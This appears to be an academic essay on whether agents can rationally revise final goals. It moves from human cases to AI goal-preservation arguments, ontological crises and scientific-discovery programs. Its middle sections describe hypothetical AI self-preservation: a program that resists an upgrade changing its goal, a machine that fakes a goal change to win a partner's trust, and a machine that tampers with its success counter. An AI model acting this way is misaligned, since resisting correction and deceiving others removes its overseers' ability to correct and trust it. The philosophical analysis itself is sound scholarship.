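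The same distinction applies to utility functions. A vague goal is compatible with many of them, including some that value sunspots more than reactions and some that value reactions more. Specifying the goal rules out some of these functions, while revising it means adopting one that was never among them. But if the student wanted all along to understand nature and only started with the Sun, she can turn to neutrino masses without revising that wider goal.

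Richardson expects his opponents to complain that he has won a "purely verbal victory". They can admit that people deliberate about ends and still deny that anyone can change them rationally. They can also say that looking for the best fit is just looking for the option that best satisfies the student's desires overall. The second objection is right if her desires already have definite strengths. Suppose being near her father is worth 30 to her, and explaining sunspots is worth 20 more than identifying the reactions. Then the nearby laboratory is better by 10, and she has found a means to what she already wanted.

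But she may still be trying to work out how strong her desires are. If she doesn't yet value a theory of sunspots more than, less than or as much as a list of reactions, she has no total to maximise. The Humean then has to say that she simply picked one. Richardson has to show that "fit" means more than whatever she ends up feeling comfortable with.

### Choosing a goal in order to have one

Schmidtz's account covers the earlier stage, when the student acquired her interest in the Sun. Suppose that at eighteen she has no subject but badly wants to settle on something to do with her life. Schmidtz calls this goal a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she can achieve it only by acquiring other goals. She considers what she is good at and what would be difficult enough to hold her interest, and she settles on solar physics. Her maieutic end is now achieved, so she stops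 pursuing it. Over the years, she comes to want to understand the Sun for its own sake.

Schmidtz argues that a goal someone chose in order to have a career need not be instrumental, because her reasons for choosing it can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. He may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get an academic job, but he finds it implausible that he must stop wanting to write when he retires. He also describes Kate, whose husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she would simply go back to looking for someone. She can't, because she had come to love him in particular.

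Schmidtz then asks what justifies the maieutic end itself. Settling on a career is one way of finding something to live for, and people who have something to live for are more likely to survive. Most people start with survival as a goal, but it eventually becomes a means to other goals they have acquired. In the full version of his model, the justifications form a circle and no goal is simply given. Williams had argued that any chain of reasons must end in a reason with no further reason behind it. Similarly, Harry Frankfurt argued that people can't ask what to care about unless they already care about something. Schmidtz agrees with Frankfurt that people need a starting point, but compares it to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind.

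A circle of this kind doesn't show that its goals are good. A miser's goals also form a circle if he hoards money to survive and wants to survive so he can hoard money.

The Humean can say that the student only found a means, since acquiring a final goal was her means of settling on a career. Schmidtz agrees, because he set out to use only ordinary means-end reasoning, but that reasoning has still given her a new final goal. A better reply for the Humean is that her devotion to the Sun had a cause that wasn't a reason. She had a reason to take up solar physics, but her devotion grew by habit, like a taste for olives. Schmidtz accepts much of this. He claims that people can be rational in choosing final goals, which does not make the goals themselves rational.

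Suppose a drug would make the student equally devoted to counting grains of sand. That would also give her something to live for. Schmidtz would ask whether this devotion would damage her ability to care about other things. He thinks we can question the choices of even a completely satisfied chess master if his devotion to chess has made him unable to find anything else important. We can use this test to judge how much a goal gives someone to live for, but not whether the Sun is more worth understanding than the sand.

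Schmidtz's account works best for people who don't yet know what they want. An agent with a definite final goal would seldom choose to acquire another, because the new goal would usually interfere with the old one.

### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that people learn what matters from experience. Suppose the student spends a summer building electronics for a neutrino detector, expecting a chore, and loves it. She also finally masters the standard model of the Sun, and is surprised to feel nothing much. The next summer, the same thing happens with another instrument and another theory. She generalizes, as she would from any series of observations, and concludes that getting instruments to work is worth doing for its own sake and that having a finished theory matters less than she thought. She changes her final goals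 accordingly.

Andrei Buckareff, in a review of the book, contrasts this with the instrumentalist view that practical reasoning starts from desires that cannot be revised. Shemmer (2020), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, says Millgram is specifically targeting the claim that desires give people reasons by themselves. If Millgram is right, the student's original desire to understand the Sun is more like a prediction that understanding it will matter, so experience can count against it.

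Fehige's theory of desire gives the Humean a good reply. Roughly, on his theory, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased to think of it when she was sober, awake, undistracted and fully aware of what it involved. Before that first summer, the student was not fully aware of what building a detector involved. The Humean can therefore say that she wanted to build instruments all along, and that experience corrected her belief about what she wanted.

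This is hard to refute, but it makes the Humean concede a good deal, namely that someone can be wrong about her own final goals for years and can find out by trying things. The student would do exactly what Millgram thinks she should do, but the Humean would say that she had changed only her opinion of her final goal and not, as Millgram would say, the goal itself.

The Humean could say instead that two summers of electronics changed her tastes, just as people come to like a song they hear often. But suppose she learns she enjoyed those summers only because she was in love with a colleague. If she then withdraws her conclusion about instruments, she must have been treating her enjoyment as evidence, because people don't usually lose an acquired taste, such as one for olives, when they learn how they acquired it. People often withdraw conclusions of this kind, so the causal explanation is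 weakest here. The Humean would have to go back to saying that she had changed a belief about her desires.

### Judging a goal by what it requires

John Dewey thought that people can't value a goal sensibly without considering the means it requires. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retells Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people start burning down houses whenever they want roast pork. Dewey argues that this would be reasonable if a goal's value didn't depend on the means of reaching it.

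Suppose the student learns that the experiment she has in mind would take twenty years of work underground. She begins to doubt that she wants to understand the Sun on those terms, and she decides to study some smaller question about it using other people's data. Dewey would say that she has revised her end in the light of the means. (Laudan's advice to drop aims that no available method can achieve is a more extreme case.)

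Here the Humean reply works well. People want both pork and houses, but they want the houses more. If understanding the Sun is worth 100 to the student and would require her to give up other things worth 120, she loses 20 by pursuing it. She can see this without changing any final goal. The reply is less convincing if she can't tell how bad twenty years underground would be until she has tried a few months of it. In that case she is learning from experience what matters to her, so the answer again depends on whether Millgram is right.

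### Vassend's puzzle

Humeans think that evidence can change a belief directly, but can rationally change a desire only by changing a belief. Standard decision theory appears to fit this view, because an agent that receives evidence changes its probabilities and keeps its utility function. But Vassend (2021) points out in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from keeping its probabilities and changing its utility function instead.

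The usual rule for changing probabilities is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* explains, an agent should take all the probability away from the outcomes that the evidence rules out and share it among the others in proportion to what they had before. It follows that after evidence E, the probability of a state of the world s should be

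P(s | E) = P(s) × P(E | s) / P(E).

An agent can get the same expected utilities by leaving P(s) unchanged and multiplying the utility of every outcome in state s by P(E | s) / P(E).

Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that neutrinos change type on their way from the Sun. A heavy-water detector is worth 100 to her if they do and 0 if they don't. A larger chlorine tank is worth 40 if they don't and 0 if they do. At first she prefers the tank, because its expected utility is 0.8 × 40 = 32, while that of the heavy-water detector is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Then a preliminary experiment gives a result that had a probability of 0.9 if neutrinos change type and 0.1 if they don't. The overall probability of that result was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

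| | Heavy water | Chlorine tank |
|---|---|---|
| She changes her probabilities | 0.692 × 100 = 69.2 | 0.308 × 40 = 12.3 |
| She changes her utilities | 0.2 × 346.2 = 69.2 | 0.8 × 15.4 = 12.3 |

Either way, she now prefers heavy water by the same margin. The two methods will also give the same result for any other choice, as long as her actions don't affect whether neutrinos change type.

The second method seems perverse because the experiment was about neutrinos and she has learned nothing about them, still thinking there is only a 0.2 chance that they change type. This objection assumes Hume's view that beliefs ought to fit the facts but there are no facts for desires to fit. That view is not part of the mathematics. *Desire Beyond Belief* describes the usual rules as compatible with Hume, and says that an opponent of Hume would have to add a rule under which certain beliefs rationally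 require certain desires. Vassend concludes that nothing justifies updating beliefs in the light of evidence while leaving desires alone, and says that there are good arguments for updating desires too.

Even if Vassend is right, the example does little to support the view that scientists need to change their final goals, because a student who changes only her probabilities makes the same choices and does equally good research. To support that view, someone would have to find a useful change in utilities that no change in probabilities could match.

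### Whether research requires a revisable final goal

If Schmidtz is right, the student could have chosen her final goal rationally, but her research didn't depend on her having done so. Someone who grew up in an observatory and never considered another career could be just as good at solar physics. Schmidtz offers his models as an account of how people could acquire their goals, and doesn't claim that everyone acquires them this way. Dewey's account doesn't make revising final goals necessary either. A researcher with a fixed utility function can give up a project that interferes too much with other things she values.

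The accounts of Kolnai, Wiggins and Richardson come closer to making the ability to question one's goals necessary for science. If research starts from vague goals, a researcher has to be able to work out what her goal amounts to. But she can do this without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing, and the more definite goal still falls within the old one. A machine with a fixed but vague final goal could do the same if it had some way of making the goal more definite. A machine with a perfectly definite goal would have nothing to specify, which would be a handicap if its designers, like Lavoisier, couldn't describe a good result in advance.

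Millgram's account is the one that could make revisable final goals necessary for research. *Hard Truths, Soft Lies, Solitary Thoughts* (2011), a review of his later work, describes practical induction as a way of learning from the new and unfamiliar, and research produces a great deal of both. Nobody in 1900 could have had an opinion about whether solar neutrinos were worth counting. If people can learn what such things are worth only from experience, and can learn in the same way that their original goals were mistaken, a researcher who couldn't revise her final goals would have to ignore some of her evidence. (If Fehige's theory is right, she only needs to be able to revise her beliefs about what those goals are.)

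A physicist might go on studying the Sun for decades after experience should have taught her to want something else. She may be wasting her life, but she can still count the Sun's neutrinos correctly. Ignoring the evidence of her experience would make her a worse scientist only if good science has to be about things that are really worth knowing.

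## Why an agent would keep its final goal, and how new concepts can force a change

A person's final goals may change as she learns, as the student's perhaps did after her summers building detectors. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a machine with a clear final goal would normally keep it, however much it learned. They think the machine could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, but would nearly always conclude that it was.

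### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom gives a similar argument under the name "goal-content integrity", and Miller and colleagues illustrate it with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks:

1. The machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it considers replacing this with the goal of making thumbtacks.
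2. Replacing a goal is an action, so the machine needs a criterion for judging whether to do it.
3. The machine hasn't changed its goal yet, so its only criterion is how many paperclips would result.
4. If it changed its goal, it would spend its time making thumbtacks, and there would be fewer paperclips.
5. It therefore keeps its goal.

In terms of utility functions, the machine should switch only if

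Σ P(o | switch) × U_old(o) > Σ P(o | keep) × U_old(o).

Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has enough wire for 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 thumbtacks. By its present utility function, keeping its goal is worth 1,000 and switching to thumbtacks is worth 0. After a switch, it would rate the thumbtacks at 1,000, but that rating doesn't affect the decision because the machine decides using its present utility function.

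Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, and he notes that in formal models, information that could never affect a decision has no value. A machine can therefore have reason to question its plans but none to question its final goal. An experiment that might change their minds has value to the physicists choosing between two detectors, but the paperclip maker would gain nothing from asking whether paperclips are worth making, because no answer could make thumbtacks look better by its only criterion.

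Bostrom adds that for software, keeping a final goal can be more fundamental than survival. A program whose final goal is to make paperclips should agree to be deleted if two copies with the same goal will replace it. It should resist an upgrade that would leave it running but change its goal to making thumbtacks.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the argument without assuming anything about what the machine wants. He draws an imagined superintelligent machine's desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it is more likely to make than chance would suggest. He finds a bias towards keeping its desires, but none towards survival or acquiring resources. The bias doesn't hold in every case, because a machine sometimes does better by giving up its goal. In one example, a machine wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but each press of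 the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, so if it protected its goal at all costs, it would never press the left button.

### When a final goal recommends its own replacement

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goal:

- Other agents can observe its goal and will treat it better if the goal is different. For example, they may refuse to deal with it unless it values keeping its promises.
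- Other agents care what its goal is, and the agent has something to gain by pleasing or frustrating them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter.

In the last case, suppose storing one clause of a utility function uses 2 units, and there is a 1% chance that the clause will ever make a difference of 100 units. The clause has an expected value of 1 unit, so the agent should delete it.

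Bostrom also mentions people who don't much like children but decide to have one, expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that they may already want to become people who care about someone in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the new goal as part of it.

In all these cases, the change serves the agent's present goals. The agent doesn't discover that an old goal was not worth pursuing, so the exceptions give little support to the idea that scientists need to make such discoveries.

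Another apparent exception is a machine that tampers with its own measure of success. Suppose a counter records how many paperclips the machine has made, and the machine finds that it can set the counter to a billion. Miller and colleagues argue that a machine whose final goal was to make paperclips wouldn't do this, because it would judge the tampering by its effect on the number of actual paperclips. If it does tamper, its designers were wrong about its final goal, which was always a high number on the counter.

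### Changing a goal to win trust

Miller and colleagues examine the case where other agents can observe a machine's goal. In their simplest example, a woman called Alice can be nice or mean to a machine, which promises her a reward for being nice. Alice foresees that the machine will have nothing to gain by rewarding her once she has been nice, so she is mean.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine makes 2 paperclips if Alice is mean and 10 if she is nice, and that giving her the promised reward reduces its total by 3. The machine then changes its utility function to subtract 5 from the number of paperclips for each promise it breaks. Giving the reward is now worth 10 − 3 = 7 to it, and keeping the reward is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Alice can see that it will give her the reward, so she is nice. The machine ends up with 7 paperclips instead of 2, which is a better result by its original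 utility function, because it replaced that function.

This works only if the machine expects to do better by the standard of its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and they can at least partly observe the change. The machine would do even better if it could convince Alice it had changed when it hadn't, so she has reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

A series of such changes can turn out badly. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third machine that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 40 of each item, while joining the third machine would give them 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared utility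 function values war at 40 and joining at 150, so they join. The former paperclip maker has now adopted a goal that opposes paperclips, although it approved of each change at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made the first change only with a clause forbidding any later change that its original utility function would reject.

They consider three environments. If a machine is much more powerful than anyone else, it doesn't need to win trust, so it keeps its goal. If it faces a few agents who could help or harm it, it will probably change its goal somewhat. If it competes with many equals and will die if it falls slightly behind, it may have to give up almost everything it originally wanted and value whatever makes it a good ally or a dangerous enemy.

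Their strong orthogonality thesis, which covers every environment, fails in the second and third because a more intelligent machine will see more clearly which changes are to its advantage. In those environments, a very intelligent machine that wanted only paperclips would come to want other things. Their weak thesis still holds because, in the first environment, a machine with no serious rivals could be brilliant and want only paperclips.

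A machine that does research could be in the second environment. It might need data from another laboratory, which shares it only with partners who value honesty for its own sake. Adopting that value would help the machine's research, but the machine would adopt it to get the data, without having evaluated whether its old goal was good.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument for goal preservation to apply even to a machine that is rational only about means. But Southan and colleagues argue that such a machine can abandon a goal without failing in means-rationality, because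 means-rationality only requires it to take the means to goals it currently has.

For example, suppose a machine wants on Monday to make 100 paperclips on Tuesday, and it has the wire ready. On Monday night it deletes this goal, and on Tuesday it makes nothing. It isn't irrational on Tuesday, because it no longer wants paperclips. On Monday it wanted them, but the work wasn't due yet. So the machine seems never to have failed to do what the goal it had at the time required.

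Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent makes no mistake about means if it drops a goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that machines will drop their goals.

The obvious reply is that the machine made its mistake on Monday night, when it still wanted paperclips and needed to keep wanting them to have any on Tuesday. Throwing away its wire that night would have been irrational at the time, even though the paperclips weren't due until Tuesday. By the same reasoning, so was throwing away the goal.

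Southan and colleagues answer that a goal differs from other means. If a machine has no wire on Tuesday, it still has its goal and fails to achieve it, but if it no longer has the goal, it isn't failing to achieve anything it wants.

Both sides can point to familiar desires. A thirsty man wants a drink, but he would be just as content if his thirst went away. A father wants his daughter to be safe, and he would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about her, because she would be in more danger if he didn't care. Southan and colleagues are right if goals are like thirst, but the reply succeeds if they are like the father's concern.

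Utility functions in this literature are usually like the father's concern. They assign numbers to what happens in the world, such as 100 for a hundred paperclips, whether or not the machine still wants the paperclips when they exist. On Monday night, the expected utility is 100 if the machine keeps the goal and 0 if it deletes it, so deleting it is a mistake at the moment of decision.

A designer could build a machine that judged each day by whatever goal it had that day, but the machine would then have a reason to give itself very easy goals. For example, if it could change its only goal on Monday night to Tuesday arriving, it could expect to succeed completely.

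Southan and colleagues have therefore shown only that whether an agent keeps its final goal depends on what kind of goal it is, as well as on the agent's being rational about means, which is narrower than their conclusion. This matters little for the claim about science, because being free to drop its final goal without making a mistake doesn't give an agent a reason to drop it. A physicist who gave up her aims for no reason would be no better at physics.

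### When science replaces the concepts in a goal

The third step of the preservation argument assumes that the machine can apply its present goal to whatever it is considering. This is easy with paperclips and thumbtacks, because the machine knows what both are. It is harder if the machine has just learned that the world doesn't contain the things its goal mentions.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function gives numbers to arrangements of atoms, but its new model of the world may not mention atoms at all. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis,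 an ontology being an agent's model of what the world contains. Lavoisier's new concepts would have caused one for any machine with a goal about phlogiston.

Designers could avoid such crises by stating the goal in terms of the machine's own observations, since a new theory doesn't change what its sensors can register. De Blanc rejects this because the designers care about the world, not the machine's sensors. A particle physicist with this kind of goal would be satisfied if her screen displayed the word "discovery", even if she had typed it herself.

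He proposes instead to translate the utility function into the new model. His method is for models with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to others with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations:

1. Match each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with a probability for each match. Do the same in the other direction.
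2. Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back.
3. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. The measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one set of probabilities approximates another.
4. Do this for every state and action, in both directions, and for the observations too. Choose the matches that make the total difference as small as possible.
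5. Give each new state s the average utility of the old states t that it matches:

U_new(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_old(t)

The names of the states play no part, so the method matches things by how they behave and not by what anyone calls them.

de Blanc tried this on a machine that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. His program searched for the best matches ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the ends matched the ends, the second and fourth of the new cells matched the second and third of the old ones, and the new middle cell matched each of the old inner cells with a probability of about a half. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, so the machine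 should still go to the right end.

The translation loses some information. If an old inner cell is translated into the new model and back, it returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. After five round trips, that probability would be about 0.57. Science doesn't go back and forth between two theories like this, but a machine whose theories changed many times might end up with a goal only loosely related to its first one.

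de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It requires too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models or a machine that gets new sensors.

### Two translations of one goal

The middle cell caused no trouble in de Blanc's example because both of the old inner cells had a utility of 0. If the machine's goal had instead been to stand in the second cell from the left, it would now have to decide whether the middle of the five cells counts as that cell. Translation A matches the middle cell to the old second cell, and translation B matches it to the old third cell. The two translations are otherwise identical.

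A simpler test than de Blanc's is to count correct predictions. With five cells and two possible moves from each, there are ten predictions. Under A, the old model gets eight right and is wrong about moving right from the second cell and left from the middle one. Under B it also gets eight right, because B is A with left and right exchanged. Both translations also correctly predict what the machine will see in every cell. No experiment in the corridor could show that one of them fits better.

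The choice still affects what the machine should do. Suppose it starts at the right end and also cares about electricity, which costs 0.1 per move.

| Where it stops | Moves | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth cell | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Middle cell | 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Second cell | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The machine should stop in the middle under A and go on to the second cell under B. If it averages A and B, as de Blanc's method roughly does, the middle is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and it should go on to the second cell. But averaging is a third translation, which counts standing in the middle as half achieving the old goal, and nothing in that goal implied this.

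The old model had no middle cell, so the old goal neither clearly included nor clearly excluded it. When the machine chooses A or B, it therefore seems to be interpreting its goal rather than revising it, as in the process of specification that Richardson described for people with vague ends. The machine would be revising its goal if it decided to stand at the right end, which clearly did not count before. In a footnote, Bostrom similarly describes an agent that changes its ontology as converting the old representation of its goal into a new one.

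Even so, the machine can't determine from the old goal or the evidence which interpretation to choose. If standing in the second cell had been an instrumental goal, the machine could have used the higher goal it served to decide. For example, if the cell mattered only because there was a lamp over it, the machine could just look for the lamp. But a final goal serves no higher goal, so the machine can't choose this way. Its designers may have had a reason for choosing that cell, but they didn't give the machine that reason.

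Similar gaps can appear even if every old state has an obvious match. Suppose a machine's goal is to grow the longest possible crystal, and it can measure length only in whole centimetres, rounded down. Later it learns to measure in millimetres. Its translated utility function gives the same value to crystals of 12.1 and 12.9 centimetres, since both used to measure 12. Most people would say it ought to prefer the longer one, but the translation doesn't include that preference. The designers would have to add a rule for extending goals to finer distinctions, such as one that favours smooth utility functions over stepped ones.

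In both examples the machine needs a way to decide what its goal means, but it can do that without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The designers could build in a crude fixed rule, such as "if two translations fit equally well, choose the one that requires fewer moves", and the machine could follow it without questioning anything.

### A goal about something that doesn't exist

A new theory may contain nothing that corresponds to the old goal. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that aims to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then works out that there is no heaven.

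If the machine is only nearly certain of this, it may carry on much as before. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.001 chance that heaven exists. If heaven doesn't exist, all its actions are worth the same, so that possibility doesn't affect its choice. It will therefore act as though heaven exists.

If the probability falls to 0, every action has the same expected utility, including replacing the machine's goal. The preservation argument then gives the machine no reason to keep its goal, but the machine also has no reason to prefer any particular replacement. It is in the same position as the scientist who cared only about certainty and learned that no theory could be certain.

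A machine whose only final goal is to understand phlogiston could do excellent chemistry until it proved that phlogiston doesn't exist. It would then have no reason to do more chemistry, while a human chemist would start work on oxygen. This example comes closer than the others to showing that science requires an agent to revise its final goal. But the machine wouldn't need to revise its goal if its designers had given it a broader one, such as understanding what happens when things burn. The example shows that a narrow final goal is a bad choice for a scientist that can't change it.

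Gillis draws a stronger conclusion in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*. He argues that if a mind can get through such crises only with a design that lets its values change, then any mind able to do science will be open to such changes. He thinks this would broadly rule out a machine that does pioneering science and then fills the universe with paperclips, though not every dangerous machine. The condition may not hold, since a fixed method of translation got de Blanc's machine through a small crisis. Nobody has shown that fixed methods must fail in larger crises, or that they would work for a change as large as the one from classical to quantum physics.

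### Totschnig's argument against fixed goals

Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2020) that a machine with general intelligence may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He uses "general intelligence" to mean a general understanding of the world that includes the machine itself. A self-driving car lacks this because it can learn only about road traffic.

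He calls the preservation argument the "finality argument" and begins with two objections that he regards as inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, so machines might too. Defenders reply that evolution gave people a muddle of instincts and social influences, and that people who seem to change a final goal never really had one. The second is that reconsidering one's aims seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders reply that this may be true only of human intelligence.

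Totschnig then disputes an assumption he finds in the finality argument, that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes about the world. He holds that an agent's beliefs affect both what its goal means and whether it regards the goal as valid.

Totschnig discusses the meaning of goals through a question that the philosopher Steve Petersen asked about the paperclip maker. If the machine has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it together, are the objects it makes still paperclips? If it decides they aren't, it will stop well before it has converted the universe. Totschnig argues that designers couldn't avoid this question by describing the objects in exact technical terms, because those terms also depend on theories. The metre, for example, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and a second. If one of these theories turned out to be wrong,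 the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

He asks what people today should do if given an old goal about the aether or phlogiston. They could read the goal as its writers understood it, but then nobody could achieve it. Or they could read it as its writers would have understood it if they had known modern science, which would require guessing what those writers would have wanted. Judges disagree in much the same way about how to read old constitutions.

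A defender of goal preservation can say that the goal has stayed the same in name and only its interpretation has changed. Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how a very intelligent machine will come to see the world, so designers can't rely on the goal's name to control what the machine does. He thinks that, for practical purposes, the machine decides for itself what its goal is.

This is a good reason to doubt that designers could predict the machine's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the machine has questioned its goal. A court can use the same rules of interpretation for a century and still reach decisions that would have surprised the people who wrote the laws. A machine could likewise apply a fixed rule of interpretation to new theories and get results its designers never expected. Totschnig also admits that we can only speculate about how far a machine's understanding of its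 goal would shift. In de Blanc's corridor, the goal of standing at the right end hardly shifted.

The argument about validity is meant to be stronger, and Totschnig calls it "incontrovertible". On this argument, a general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only because some higher value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised, whatever its designers had told it to do.

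The argument's weak point is its premise that every goal needs support from a higher value. If the higher value also needs support, the series never ends and no goal is ever valid. If some value needs no support, a defender of the argument has to explain why making paperclips couldn't be that value for a machine. The man in Hume's example hates pain for its own sake, and this doesn't mean he is confused about what goals are.

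Totschnig refers to his earlier article on where values come from. He considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He expects a general intelligence to change its original goal whichever of these is right. His claim is least convincing for the agent's own will, since a machine that took its will to be the source of value might find that it wills making paperclips, and so keep that goal.

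Totschnig's argument also requires the machine's understanding to influence what it does. A machine could learn everything philosophers have written about value, predict accurately that people would call its goal pointless, and continue to make paperclips, just as many people understand the reasons against smoking and still smoke. Bostrom writes that Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. To rule this out, Totschnig would have to show that a machine can't understand the reasons against its goal without being moved by them.

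## What research programs do with goals they are given or choose

Totschnig's machine is imaginary, but people have written programs that do parts of a scientist's work. Some pursue an objective fixed by their designers. Others choose their own tasks using a built-in measure of interest, and at least one kind of search seems to have no objective. If doing science requires the ability to question one's own goals, programs with fixed goals should fail by persisting with something a good scientist would have dropped. But a program can also fail because it judges its options badly, and that kind of failure is weak evidence about whether science requires questioning one's goals.

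### A fixed objective for designing detectors

Gravitational waves are slight distortions of space that spread out from violent events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms, and combine the light when it returns. A passing wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms, which changes the combined light. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes Urania, a program that searches for better detector designs.

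Ten optical elements, each a mirror or a beamsplitter (which reflects some of the light and lets the rest through), can form more than 100 million arrangements, each with its own numerical settings. No program could try them all, so the physicists defined a grid of beamsplitters surrounded by mirrors, with light entering at the edges. A mirror set to be perfectly transparent has no effect, so choosing the settings also chooses the arrangement. A three-by-three grid of beamsplitters has up to 187 settings, and a five-by-five grid has 463. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that the larger grid has about 10^30 configurations, and that people had explored perhaps ten fundamentally different ones in sixty years.

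Urania simulates each design and gives it a score:

score = sensitivity over the target frequencies − penalty for too much laser power in the optics − penalty for too much light on the photodetectors

Each penalty is close to zero up to a limit and rises steeply beyond it. The search then works as follows:

1. Fill a pool with thousands of designs, many with random settings.
2. Pick designs from the pool, favouring those with better scores, and change each one slightly at random.
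3. Adjust the settings step by step until the score stops improving. If the result beats the original design, put it in the original's place.
4. Meanwhile, pick other designs, remove any parts that make no difference to sensitivity, and add the simpler versions to the pool.

The physicists compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. They first optimised Voyager's settings for each purpose, so that a design could outperform it only through a better arrangement.

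| Purpose | Frequencies | Greatest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced more than 50 designs that beat Voyager. The best design for neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, which means it could register events 4.1 times as far away. It would cover 4.1³, or about 69, times as much space, so it should record about 69 times as many events. These gains are all in simulation, and Krenn and colleagues say that physicists still have to study how well they could control such detectors and how much noise and lost light the designs could tolerate.

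Urania can't question its objective, but the physicists changed it. Urania calculates a design's sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies. When it used fewer, it found designs that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. Later, the physicists simplified some of the best designs and found that heat in the mirrors would cause unacceptable noise. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Urania did the searching in the loop that Battleday and Gershman describe, and people noticed when it was solving the wrong problem.

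A program that could not change its first score would have kept producing useless detectors, which is the kind of failure we would expect if science requires the ability to question one's own goals. But the score was only a means to a detector that works, just as the chess player's measure of a position is only a means to winning, so changing the score did not require anyone to question a final goal.

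Target frequencies are harder to correct in this way, because physicists chose them for events they already expected. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that they would really like to discover "the wild new astrophysical thing no one has imagined". A program can't score a design by how well it would detect such a signal, because no one can simulate something no one has imagined. Covering a wide range of frequencies helps, but the physicists still have to decide how much sensitivity to known events to give up for a chance of finding unknown ones. Krenn and colleagues expect their method to work on any problem with a huge search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective, but Lavoisier had neither of the last two when he began.

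### How AM chose its tasks

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program with no particular problem to solve. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) says he wanted a field whose activities had no specific goal, and he chose elementary mathematics. He gave AM 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM's only activity was to choose one aspect of one concept, such as its examples or definition, and try to fill it in. In doing so, it often defined new concepts, which it could then investigate.

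AM kept a list of possible tasks and normally worked on the one with the highest priority. Each task had one or more reasons in its favour, and each reason had a rating R between 0 and 1,000. AM calculated the priority as

√(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1,000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

where A is the worth of the kind of action, F is the worth of the aspect of the concept, and C is the worth of the concept itself. The first factor could not exceed 1.

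For example, the task of checking examples of prime numbers might have four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is then √420,000 / 1,000, or 0.648. If checking has a worth of 100, examples 700 and primes 800, the second factor is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. AM would spend up to a tenth as many seconds on the task, or about 41, before moving on.

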